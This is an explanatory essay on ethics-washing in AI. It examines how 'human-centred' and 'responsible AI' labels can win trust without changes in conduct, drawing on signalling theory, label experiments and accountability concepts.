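# Ethics-Washing and the Labels "Human-Centred AI" and "Responsible AI"

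## What ethics-washing means

Ethics-washing means signalling a commitment to ethics without doing enough to fulfil it. Many recent accusations of ethics-washing concern artificial intelligence. Companies, governments and universities call their AI "human-centred" (usually "human-centric" in EU documents) to say that they build it around human needs, values and control. They call it "responsible" to say that they follow principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Critics object that an organisation can win trust with these labels without settling who takes part in its decisions, who checks its work and what happens if it breaks its commitments. They rarely dispute the aims themselves.

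Suppose that a company selling software that ranks job applicants puts this on its website:

> We build human-centred AI. Responsible AI principles guide all our work, and people are at the heart of every decision.

The company is invented, but its wording is ordinary and could all be true. An applicant who reads it still does not know whether any applicant had a say in what the software rewards, whether anyone outside the product team tests the software for bias, or whether such a tester could stop a release. "People" may mean the recruiters who buy the product rather than the applicants it ranks. The company can also say that principles "guide" its work even if managers would have done that work the same way without them.

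### The word and its neighbours

"Ethics-washing" is a recent term. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, used it to criticise policymakers who offered ethics as an easier alternative when they were unable or unwilling to regulate technology. A note to his title refers to a talk that the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. The term spread in 2019. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, link its prominence to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who that year applied it to the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped to write. The same spring, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later, and commentators used the term again. By the end of the year, Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, was describing a backlash in which people dismiss ethics itself because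 companies misuse it. Academics took up the term more slowly. As of April 2024, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, found only 20 English-language documents in the Web of Science database with the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and 15 of those defined it.

The term "ethics-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means signalling a commitment to the environment without sufficiently putting it into practice. In AI washing, a firm misstates whether or how far its product uses AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a firm that rebrands a rules-based workflow as AI-powered. It also counts an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it as AI washing, whereas *AI-washing* (2025) reports that the term has so far covered only exaggerated claims of AI use. The narrower sense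 is more useful because an engineer can inspect a product to check whether it uses AI, but can't tell from the code whether managers listen to their ethics staff. "Safetywashing" is a form of ethics-washing in which a developer presents a product, or research that mainly makes AI more capable, as a gain in safety when it is not.

### Intention, behaviour or both

Biddle and his co-authors found that the definitions of ethics-washing in this literature overlap but differ, and that all of them fit one schema. In that schema, ethics-washing is signalling about ethics combined with an intention or behaviour that does not sufficiently match the signal. Signalling includes advertising campaigns and actions such as recruiting ethics experts and publicising their work.

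Some writers define ethics-washing by an organisation's behaviour, which is to exaggerate its ethical record or fail to do what its stated commitments require. Others define it by the organisation's intention, usually to improve public relations or forestall regulation. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, leans towards intention when he describes technology companies publishing guidelines as a means to "wash away" concerns about their policies. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) emphasises conduct. It describes ethics ending up in values pages and principles documents while product roadmaps and release cycles shape the real decisions.

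Some accounts of ethics-washing refer to both intention and outcome. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, which is about universities, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues define ethics-washing as a sponsor deliberately using joint research to draw criticism away from one of its own problems. They also expect that in such cases the research makes no significant difference to whether anyone adopts the technology. In one of their illustrations, a doctoral student, "Adam", hears on arrival that his team will directly implement his ethical recommendations, then watches his colleagues set them aside.

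Adam's case also exposes a weakness in Schultz and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether any substantive ethical theory, argument or application is in place and whether ethicists are involved. A company could avoid the charge of ethics-washing by employing an ethicist whom nobody listens to.

For someone outside the organisation, the choice between these accounts is mostly practical. Biddle and colleagues adopt the behavioural one because they want to know how anyone could tell that an organisation is ethics-washing, which requires conduct that others can observe. Talk of intentions is very hard to use for this, though they do not hold that it is illegitimate. Herzog and colleagues point out that a sponsor may pay for a professorship in anticipation of future trouble, and that the people who apply for the post may never find out. A job applicant who only reads a company's website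 is even less likely to discover its intentions. It is also unclear whose intention counts. The engineer who drafted the hiring company's principles may believe in them, while the marketing director wanted a slogan and the chief executive wanted to calm an investor.

Another advantage of the behavioural account is that it does not require anyone to settle what is ethical. The outsider compares the organisation's conduct with the commitments it has signalled, whatever they are. Someone who thinks software should never rank job applicants has a serious objection to the hiring company, but that objection alone does not support a charge of ethics-washing.

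### Four test cases

A rival firm whose software rejects applicants over fifty at twice the rate of other applicants may well be breaking the law. But if it has never published anything about ethics, it is not ethics-washing on any of these accounts, because it sends no signal. A firm can therefore avoid the charge by keeping quiet, so innocence of ethics-washing is no evidence of good behaviour. Similarly, if a firm claims only to obey the law, an outsider should measure it against the law and nothing higher. However, as Biddle and colleagues observe, AI organisations that advertise their ethics typically assert or imply that they do more than that.

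A firm that sincerely tries to be ethical and fails is harder to classify. Suppose its founders sincerely promise to test every release for bias and hire two people to do it, but the release schedule doubles and half the releases go out untested. On an intention-based account, this is not ethics-washing. In *Ethicswishing*, the technologist Robin Berjon uses the title word for such cases, defining it as the belief that a commitment to ethics and an understanding of technology are enough to equip someone to build technology for social good. Berjon reserves "washing" for those who deliberately use ethics to improve their image or dodge regulation.

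On the behavioural account, the same firm is ethics-washing if the gap is wide enough. Biddle and his co-authors don't say how wide that is, but they suggest in a footnote that both the degree of the mismatch and the harm it can do should count. A small shortfall may be mere exaggeration. Overstating one's bias testing is more serious where the system can lead to a false arrest or a lost job. In this example, the founders' mismatch is large and the potential harm is serious. Calling this "washing" may sound harsh, but it need not accuse the founders of lying, since the behavioural account treats blame as a separate question. Applicants who trusted the promise were misled to the same extent whatever the founders hoped. Berjon's distinction matters more in choosing a remedy, because sincere founders may only need more testers.

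The executives of a third firm, by contrast, care nothing for fairness. They promise the same tests only to keep a regulator away, but they carry out every one. This is ethics-washing on an account based on intention alone, but not on the behavioural account. The behavioural account seems right here, because applicants get exactly what the firm promised them. Knowing the motive would still help outsiders predict the firm's conduct, since a firm that tests only to impress a regulator will probably stop when the regulator looks elsewhere. Outsiders can charge it with ethics-washing once it stops. Keeping the promise may also help prevent a law that would have required more. That is a real harm, but a different kind from breaking a promise.

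The last case, the hiring company from the beginning, is a difficult one for the behavioural account. It is hard to think of anything the company could do that would break its promise that "people are at the heart of every decision". If no conduct would count as a breach, then the company's conduct cannot fail to match its signal, and the account does not class it as ethics-washing. The less a company promises, the more easily it avoids the charge, even though empty promises are a large part of what critics of ethics-washing complain about.

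Real commitments have this defect too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines the promises that AI companies have made to the US government since 2023. It finds that some of them, such as "protect children", are too vague in intent, especially for large companies that play many roles in the supply of AI. Apart from the one on public reporting, the commitments don't specify how the public can verify what a company did. Berjon shows how little such language rules out by quoting several declarations of corporate responsibility that a reader would readily attribute to a technology executive, then revealing that they all come from the tobacco company Philip Morris.

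Defining ethics-washing by intentions does not help much, because that covers a vague promise only if the vagueness is part of a plan, which outsiders cannot see either. Another approach is to hold the company to what its words imply. An ordinary reader probably takes "responsible AI" to mean that somebody checks the software and can have it changed, so if nobody does, the company's conduct does not match its words. But readers will differ about what a phrase implies, and the company can always reply that it never said so. A third approach could treat the vagueness itself as ethics-washing, since outsiders can observe that a company has published a promise and declines to say what would break it. That stretches the definition of ethics-washing as a mismatch between words and conduct, because a company that has offered only a slogan is not failing to act as it said it would.

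Until the company says what would count as a breach, nobody can assess its claim, so it is probably better to withhold judgment. An outsider should record the claim as not yet assessable, because recording it as a pass would give the company credit for promising nothing.

### Participation and accountability

A more definite statement from the hiring company would have to specify at least who has a say in the software and to whom the company must answer for it. Organisations also use the terms for these two things loosely.

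Participation is the involvement of people affected by a system in decisions about it. The term can be misleading because it covers everything from being asked for an opinion to holding a veto. Applicants in a focus group participate, and so would a panel of applicants that could block a release. Only the panel has a decision right, which is a recognised power to approve, change or refuse something rather than just comment on it.

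Accountability has a stricter definition, from work on the institutions of the European Union. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that accountability is one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against", which people use for almost anything good in government. He narrows it to a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or an audit office, or a single person such as a minister or a journalist. Consequences can include fines, a veto, a forced resignation or damaging publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement, for example, usually has to leave enforcement to others. Bovens requires that consequences be possible because this distinguishes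 being held to account from merely giving out information.

Transparency is therefore not the same as accountability. A company that publishes its test results gives a forum information it can use, but publication does not oblige any forum to examine it. Participation is not accountability either, because people take part before a decision is made, whereas an actor gives account afterwards. Consultation by itself also involves no justification, judgement or consequences. Bovens admits that the difference can be small in practice. Still, the hiring company could hold monthly workshops with applicants and put all its data online without having to answer to anyone.

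Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. She took no responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had changed hands without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead. She was explaining the company's conduct in public, and the audience could presumably question her, but it could not require the company to justify itself or impose consequences for a bad answer.

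As a remedy, Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. They include early and regular participation by outsiders, a mechanism for independent external oversight, transparent decision procedures, and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. None of them mentions consequences. A company could therefore meet all six with an overseer whose careful reports its managers ignore, and it would still not be accountable by Bovens's definition. Holding the hiring company accountable would take something more like an outside body that can demand the bias tests, question the managers about them and have the software withdrawn.

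## How a label can win trust without changing conduct

Job applicants can't demand to see the bias tests of a company that sells hiring software, and most of the firms that buy the software will never ask for them. Both have to judge the company by what it tells them. Game theorists have worked out when such statements are informative, which explains how a label like "responsible AI" can spread through an industry without any firm changing what it does.

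### Cheap talk and costly signals

A firm, the sender, knows how carefully it tests its software, and a buyer, the receiver, would like to know. The firm sends a message, the buyer forms a belief and acts on it, and the outcome matters to both. "Cheap talk" is a message that takes no money or effort to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and contains nothing the receiver can verify.

Cheap talk can still be informative. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers, beginning with a sender who sees how a coin lands and a receiver who has to guess. If both gain whenever the receiver guesses correctly, the sender has no reason to lie, and the two will eventually settle on a shared code even if they start without a common language.

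Labels become unreliable when the firm's interests diverge from the buyer's. Careful and careless firms both want the buyer to think they are careful, and a careless firm can copy whatever words a careful one uses. A buyer who realises this learns nothing from the words and keeps her earlier beliefs. Game theorists call this "pooling", because both types of firm send the same message. Rosenstock concludes that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and nothing about a statement ensures that.

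A message is informative only if a careless firm would rather not send it. The economist Michael Spence made this point about education in 1973. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find the degree harder to get. Wen and Guo (2026) restate the condition in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*: a signal that costs both types of sender the same cannot separate them. A costly signal, in this sense, is one that costs an insincere sender more than a sincere one. High expense alone is not enough, because if a firm spent a million on launching its AI principles, a careless rival with the same budget could do the same.

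Wen and Guo add that generative AI has made it almost equally easy for every firm to produce sophisticated narratives about its technology, whatever the firm can actually do. They are writing about claims of technical capability, but the problem is at least as serious for ethical claims, because a language model can draft a set of AI principles in a minute for a firm that has never tested its systems.

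### A worked example

In this invented example, 40% of the firms selling hiring software are careful and 60% are careless. Buyers know these proportions but can't tell which firm is which. Any firm can put a "responsible AI" label on its product, and nobody checks. The label costs a firm 1 and brings in 10 of extra business, so every firm adopts it and gains 9. A buyer who sees the label still puts the chance that the firm is careful at 40%.

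A label that tells buyers nothing is still worth 10, perhaps because buyers would treat a missing label as a bad sign. A firm that dropped the label would then lose business, so even a careful firm that thinks it is meaningless has reason to keep it.

Now suppose that somebody checks the labelled firms, and that a firm which fails the check pays a penalty, *P*, on top of the cost of the label. The check is poor. It catches a careless firm with a probability of only 0.1, and it wrongly flags a careful firm with a probability of 0.02. Each firm weighs its expected gain from adopting the label:

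- A careless firm expects 10 − 1 − 0.1*P*, which is negative once *P* exceeds 90.
- A careful firm expects 10 − 1 − 0.02*P*, which stays positive until *P* reaches 450.

With any penalty between 90 and 450, only careful firms adopt the label, so a buyer who sees it knows the firm is careful. If the penalty is 200, a careful firm expects to gain 5 and a careless one to lose 11. Below 90, every firm adopts the label, as before. Above 450, no firm does, and buyers are back to assuming a 40% chance that a firm is careful.

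The check would miss nine careless firms in ten, but a penalty of at least nine times what the label brings in would make up for that. Such a penalty would deter a start-up less than an established company, because the start-up would just go bankrupt.

If a check flags careful and careless firms with the same probability, *q*, no penalty can deter only the careless ones. Both types expect 9 − *qP* from adopting the label, so any penalty that deters careless firms also deters careful ones. When the check is only slightly better at distinguishing them, only a narrow range of penalties works. If it flagged careful firms with a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.02, the penalty would have to fall between 90 and 112.5.

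The hiring company's slogan, "people are at the heart of every decision", has this problem. No conduct would clearly breach it, so even an enormous fine would not make it informative. The claim "We test every release for bias" at least gives an inspector something to look for.

A label can separate careful firms from careless ones perfectly without improving any of them. In the example, the careless firms drop the label and change nothing else. With a penalty of 200, a firm that became careful would gain 5 from the label, so it has a reason to reform only if being careful costs it less than 5. Buyers would know which firms to avoid, but that would do little for job applicants, who don't choose the software.

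### Four kinds of costly signal

A 2023 report on AI and costly signals from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes four ways to tie a message to a political, reputational or monetary loss for the sender. The report is mainly about governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
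|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does afterwards | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but its later actions can offset them | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

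By the standard of the worked example, none of these is informative just because it is expensive. A testing laboratory costs a careless firm as much to build as a careful one. It is evidence of care only if the careful firm gets more out of it, perhaps because it would have needed the laboratory anyway. An investment in interpretable models works in a similar way, since a firm that uses what it learns to fix its products recovers some of the money, while a firm that never looks recovers nothing. Instalments have the advantage of repetition. If an outside verifier comes back every year with the check from the example, and each year's result is independent, a careless firm has a 41% chance of being caught at least once in five years. A careful firm has about a 10% chance of a false alarm. (How real audits perform is a matter for "Audits, certificates and transparency scores".)

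Most ethical labels are attempts at "tying hands", which means making a public commitment that does the sender no harm if kept but damages its reputation if broken. International-relations scholars call that damage an "audience cost". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses this kind of signal as a way the United States might reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The signal is credible only if the audience cost exceeds what even a badly motivated sender would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest doubt that it would in the American case. Voters, for instance, may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seems to benefit them.

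The hiring company's audience is divided in much the same way. The employers who buy the software may not mind if the company skips its bias tests and charges less. The applicants would mind, but they aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a government's intentions change as its personnel and their aims change. Companies change owners too, so a promise from sincere founders is weak evidence of what the company will do after a takeover.

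Rosenstock points out that cheap signals require little change in behaviour, but expensive ones may keep a company from competing successfully. If proving that it was careful cost the hiring company more than the 10 the label brings in, it would be better off being careful without trying to prove it.

### How people respond to labels

Several experiments suggest that a label alone can raise people's trust. Unlike the buyer in the worked example, real people often don't ask which firms would have adopted the label.

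De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked 128 people, mostly in Germany, to imagine applying for a job at a company that uses a fictional system called MyJob to decide who gets an interview. Everyone read the same description of MyJob, and half also saw a "Trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation. The label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and willingness to use it by 1.10 points on seven-point scales. In a second experiment with 232 people, the same label raised willingness to use the system by 2.21 points. A version that also listed the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points.

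Both samples came from social media and direct messages. A third experiment, with 846 people who roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, found smaller effects. Trust in the system's competence averaged 5.06 with the label and 4.27 without it, and willingness to use it averaged 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without. The label worked about as well for a system that screens job applicants as for one that recommends music.

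The third experiment also measured how a label affects competitors. People who had seen a labelled system rated the competence of a second, unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. The effect is modest, but this kind of pressure would keep every firm in the worked example paying for an empty label.

These figures can't be relied on too heavily, partly because no participant was actually applying for a job. In the third experiment, the researchers also told participants that the unlabelled systems had not received a certificate, which no real firm would print on its product. They told those who saw the label that a panel of experts had verified the system, so the experiment tested third-party certification. A slogan that a company awards itself may well have less effect.

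In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested a real label, which a Swiss foundation awards after an audit against 35 criteria. They asked 302 people, representative of Switzerland in age and gender, to rate their trust in two AI systems from 0 to 100, showed them the label, and asked again. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses such as hiring, loans and medical diagnosis, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses such as route planning. The effects on trust and willingness to use were small to medium (Hedges' *g*, a difference in standard deviations, ranged from 0.27 to 0.51). The study had no control group, and because participants rated the same systems before and after seeing the label, they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

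Although 81% of participants said they would prefer an AI system with the label, only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, and only two indicated that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, covered what they had expected. One interviewee called the criteria "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah".

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people to imagine handing over part of an inheritance to one of four financial advisers: an automated one with no assurance of quality,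 an automated one certified by a reliable agency, an automated one with a mathematical proof that it took clients' preferences into account, or a certified human. The type of adviser had almost no effect on trust, though people whose adviser came with the proof tended to invest somewhat more. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed mattered far more.

This null result weakens the hope that hard-to-fake signals will displace easily faked ones. A mathematical proof is about as hard to fake as a signal can be, but it helps only people who understand why. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues wanted verification of AI systems more than anything else, but they understood verification seals less than any other kind of seal.

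The choice of adjective seems to matter little. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines and scenarios about driving assistance that differed only in which of those two words they used. "Trustworthy" raised two of the 13 outcomes, perceived ease of use and the sense that the system was benevolent. With that many comparisons, chance could explain at least one of these differences. The experiment compared two favourable words, so it can't be used to judge the effect of either word against no label.

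Together, these experiments suggest that a label can raise people's trust if they believe it comes from a credible outside body. The effect ranged from nothing to a couple of points on a seven-point scale. It is unclear why the results vary so much, though the issuer's standing is plausibly part of the reason. In the experiments where trust rose, the system was the same with and without the label.

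*AI-washing* offers the nearest comparison for whether audiences punish a false label, although its experiment tested claims to use AI rather than claims to use it ethically. In the experiment, 401 Americans read about a fictional health insurer and then learned whether its statement about using AI was true. Participants rated the insurer about the same whether its claim to use AI was false (2.44 out of 7) or honest (2.49; *d* = −0.04). They rated it much lower when it had falsely denied using AI (2.12) than when its denial was honest (3.39; *d* = 0.97). Audiences may therefore tolerate one corporate falsehood and resent another. A false claim to test for bias could get either reaction, because the firm is both boasting and hiding something. Participants were also always told the truth, which job applicants rarely learn.

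### Aspirational talk

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) offers the strongest reply to all this. It treats talk about corporate social responsibility (CSR) as a kind of action that partly makes an organisation what it is, and rejects the assumption that such talk is superficial. When a company announces an ideal it does not yet meet, it is also addressing its own staff, and it gives everyone a standard to hold it to. A gap between words and conduct may therefore be an early stage of improvement. If critics insist that companies should claim only what they have already achieved, companies may learn to aim low or say nothing.

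In the worked example, the hiring company's talk helps create the check and the penalty. If a journalist discovers that half of its releases went out untested, the company's public promise to test them all makes the story more damaging. An engineer who wants more testers can quote the promise in a budget meeting. This could happen even if the executives never meant the promise, because other people can take it more seriously than they did.

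There is some evidence of this from banking. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of large projects that banks finance. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, they argue that banks which adopt such a standard largely for show can be drawn into taking it seriously, as the stories that the banks and their critics tell about it raise expectations. A case study of one industry can't show how much the banks would have changed anyway. Campaign groups were also watching the banks closely, which is not true of most firms that sell hiring software.

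Christensen and his co-authors claim only that aspirational talk has the potential to bring about improvement, and the mechanism they describe depends on several conditions. The ideal must be definite enough for people to notice when the company falls short and to quote it in their criticism. Someone must also be able to press the company to meet the ideal, such as employees who can criticise it without risking their jobs, or outsiders who can find out what it does. That pressure must continue after a change of management.

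The company must also present the ideal as an aim. "We intend to test every release" is an aspiration, whereas "we test every release" is false if the company doesn't. Labels such as "responsible AI" blur this distinction because they describe the product as it is now, but people judge them as leniently as they would a goal. Even an honest aspiration needs a date. Without one, the company can answer every complaint by saying that it is still working towards the goal, and outsiders will be no better able to contradict it after ten years than on the first day.

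## What "human-centred AI" says and what it leaves open

"Human-centred" was the name of a design method long before anyone applied the term to AI. During the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, as Xu (2026) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, manufacturers designed computers mainly for experts and often neglected everyone else. Designers responded with a procedure for finding out what ordinary users needed. An outsider who sees a company's paperwork can tell whether it followed that procedure, but the label that governments and companies now put on AI is much harder to check.

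### From a method to a virtue

The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for human-centred design, ISO 13407, in 1999. In it, ISO (1999) already called for the active involvement of users. Its successor, ISO 9241-210, has four requirements, which Wolters (2015) summarises in *ISO Requirements for Human-Centred Design*:

1. Understand and specify the context of use: who will use the system, for what tasks and in what environment.
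2. Specify the users' requirements in detail.
3. Produce a design that meets those requirements.
4. Evaluate the design from the users' point of view and modify it.

The current edition, from ISO (2019), also includes the principle that users are involved throughout design and development. If the company that sells hiring software claimed to follow this standard, an auditor could ask for its description of the users, its list of requirements and a record of what it changed after testing. The audit wouldn't help job applicants much, because the company would probably define its users as the recruiters who operate the software. None of the standard's six principles, as the consultancy Userfocus lists them, gives even a recruiter the power to refuse a design.

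According to Xu, Stanford University founded the first research institute for human-centred AI in 2018. The phrase entered international policy a year later. The EU's expert group on AI, whose guidelines Metzinger helped write and then attacked, described a human-centric approach as one that "strives to ensure that human values are central" to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called AI "a tool that has to serve people" and made greater well-being its final goal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles the same year and titled one of them "human-centred values and fairness".

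A summary of the standard, BSI's *Ergonomics of human system interaction human centred design for interactive systems* (2019), mentions well-being as a benefit of using the design method. The Commission's version makes well-being the goal and leaves out the method.

The label has since spread further. Recital 8 of the EU's AI Act supports a "European human-centric approach to AI", as Costa (2024) points out in *Building on the EU's unique strategy for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duty of its own, though the Act's articles do impose duties, with penalties. Universities in Eindhoven and Delft teach human-centred AI as a specialism. IBM's researchers define it as an emerging discipline that aims to amplify human abilities rather than displace them, preserve human control, and deliver transparency, equitable outcomes and privacy.

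These definitions list values and results, so there is no specific document an auditor could request to check whether human values are central. Costa also cites the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's objection that terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested. People may use the same word without noticing that they disagree about what it requires. An employer may think hiring software is fair if it ranks everyone by the same criteria, while an applicant with a gap in her CV after an illness may think the criteria themselves are unfair.

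### The practices Shneiderman specifies

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gives "human-centred AI" a more definite meaning. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both. A modern camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer still decides what to photograph. Shneiderman was reacting to a scale that two engineers, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, published in 1978. It runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human, so more automation always means less human control.

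He recommends this combination for complex and poorly understood tasks, but not for everything. An airbag has to work without human control because there is no time for any, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. His example of too little human control is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also kill, so he approves of devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars.

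Shneiderman recommends practices for each of three goals. For reliability, engineers should keep audit trails, run benchmark tests and continuously check data for quality and bias. For safety, managers should invite staff to report problems, have internal boards review failures and near misses, and publish reports of failures. For trustworthiness, outside bodies should review a system's design, operation and maintenance. These include regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the large accounting firms, insurers and professional associations. On a later web page with the same title, Shneiderman (2022) refers to fifteen recommendations for putting these practices into effect.

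This is a substantive answer to the charge that "human-centred" means nothing. If a company adopted his list, outsiders would have a dozen things to check and could see if the company fell short.

Enforcement is the weaker part. Of the outside bodies, only regulators can normally compel an unwilling company to submit to checks. A certifier can withhold its certificate and an insurer can refuse cover, but in most markets a software company can do without either. The practices for engineers and managers depend on the company's own leadership. Shneiderman's 2020 list of independent overseers includes "companies with proven capacity to build, operate, and maintain technology", which are an odd choice to oversee their own industry. He acknowledges in the same work that the oversight structures need much deeper discussion.

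The control he describes also belongs mainly to whoever operates the system. With well-designed hiring software, a recruiter could see why a candidate ranks low and change the weights, but the candidate could do neither.

The defenders also disagree on what counts as human-centred. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates, while Xu accepts that an AI system can be a collaborator as well as a tool, provided humans keep the leading role and ultimate authority. A firm that advertises an "AI colleague" might therefore satisfy Xu while doing what Shneiderman warns against. Xu also concedes that human-centred AI remains difficult to implement, and blames this largely on a lack of comprehensive methods for putting it into practice.

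### What practitioners think it means

Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, starts from the observation that there is no consensus on what the phrase covers. Pyae collected 81 definitions from academic papers, company websites, international organisations and educational videos, and extracted 78 attributes from them. Fifteen attributes appeared in more than half of the definitions, and Pyae kept them all. The other 63 appeared in 20% to 50% of the definitions. A panel of 15 experts rated those for importance, and Pyae kept 11 that scored above the average. Finally, 120 AI professionals and other experts rated the remaining 26 attributes from 1 to 7. Pyae sorted them into four tiers by average score:

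| Tier | Attributes and average scores |
|---|---|
| Primary | Human values 5.91, human benefits 5.75, user-centric data 5.73, human trust 5.72, human-centric design 5.67, human needs 5.66, human-centred design principles 5.63 |
| Secondary | User-friendliness 5.50, usability 5.48, user needs 5.47, human decision-making 5.45, human dignity 5.42, human control 5.38 |
| Tertiary | Human well-being 5.34, human insights 5.34, user involvement 5.33, empathy 5.29, human factors 5.28, human experience 5.25, feedback 5.25 |
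| Quaternary | Human goals 5.17, human cognition 5.08, stakeholder engagement 5.07, human behaviours 4.98, user models 4.93, human emotions 4.82 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With 120 raters, each average could be off by about 0.2 in either direction, so the study can't rank user involvement against human control. The gap of 0.84 between human values and stakeholder engagement is unlikely to be due to chance. Stakeholder engagement, which Pyae defines as involving users, developers and communities in design, came 23rd out of 26. Its average of 5.07 is well above the midpoint of the scale, so the raters did not dismiss it, but they rated it far below human values, which hardly anyone would oppose.

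Accountability is not among the 26 attributes, though it may have been one of the 52 that Pyae discarded. Pyae does mention it as one of the things that foster human trust. The EU's expert group, by contrast, made accountability one of its seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". Two of the seven attributes in Pyae's top tier, "human-centric design" and "human-centred design principles", repeat the term the study set out to explain.

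Pyae acknowledges that the study underrepresented end users and policymakers, that the raters' fields may have influenced their answers, and that the data are self-reported. Pyae recruited participants by email, social media and messaging apps, and some had only a basic knowledge of AI. They rated each attribute separately and didn't have to choose between, say, usability and a role for the people affected, so the ratings don't show what they would give up when a deadline approached.

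The frequency counts are odd as well. Pyae planned to drop attributes that appeared in fewer than 20% of the definitions, but 15 and 63 add up to the full 78, so there were none to drop. If the counts are right, the average definition contained at least 20 of the attributes. IBM's definition is two sentences long and contains perhaps eight. Either most of the other definitions were much longer or Pyae counted attributes generously.

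### Which human, and at the centre of what?

Some critics object to the word "human". In *The Order of Things* (1966), the philosopher Michel Foucault argued that the human, as something for the sciences to study and define, is a recent invention that may not last. Critics of human-centred AI worry because people have often used definitions of the human to exclude others. Some advocates of human-centred AI also hope to combine human and machine intelligence, and anyone who declined to take part might then count for less. These objections have little bearing on hiring software, because a company can ignore applicants without anyone doubting that they are human.

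A more damaging objection from the same direction is that no developer claims to be "machine-centred". People build AI for human purposes, if only to make money, so the label excludes nobody and any company can adopt it without changing what it does. Defenders can reply that a company can neglect people without declaring that it will. Boeing, for example, never announced that it was putting machines before pilots. But only someone who, like Shneiderman, has said what would count as neglect can give this reply.

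Humans supplied the biased data and designed the biased systems, but it is still consistent to hope that more human control will reduce bias. An editor can catch a writer's mistakes even though both are human. The Foucauldian critics see this hope as inconsistent, but they are right that adding a person to a process does not guarantee a better result.

In *Which Humans?*, a paper for the US Computing Research Association, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) accept the aim of human-centred AI and ask who it is for. One answer is the people who develop AI, who have historically not been representative of the population, so the paper argues for broadening who enters the profession. The other is the people who use AI systems or live with their consequences, such as those affected by software that helps US child-welfare agencies assess risks and decide where to place children. The paper argues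 that if developers leave out caseworkers, foster families and the young people themselves, the resulting decisions can harm the young people and drive caseworkers out of the job.

The second answer is much stronger. A more varied workforce may notice problems that a narrower one would miss, but a developer who grew up in foster care still works for the vendor and has no mandate from anyone in care today. The second answer still leaves a difficulty, because the groups in the example want different things. A caseworker may want a quick recommendation that protects her if a placement goes wrong, while a teenager may want to stay near his school. Mihalcea and colleagues recognise that values can conflict and that the wish to scale up a system can work against the communities it serves, but they don't say whose view should prevail. Some of their recommendations do address power. They want research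 funders to assess proposals for community leadership as well as engagement, and governments to require regular audits of AI's social effects.

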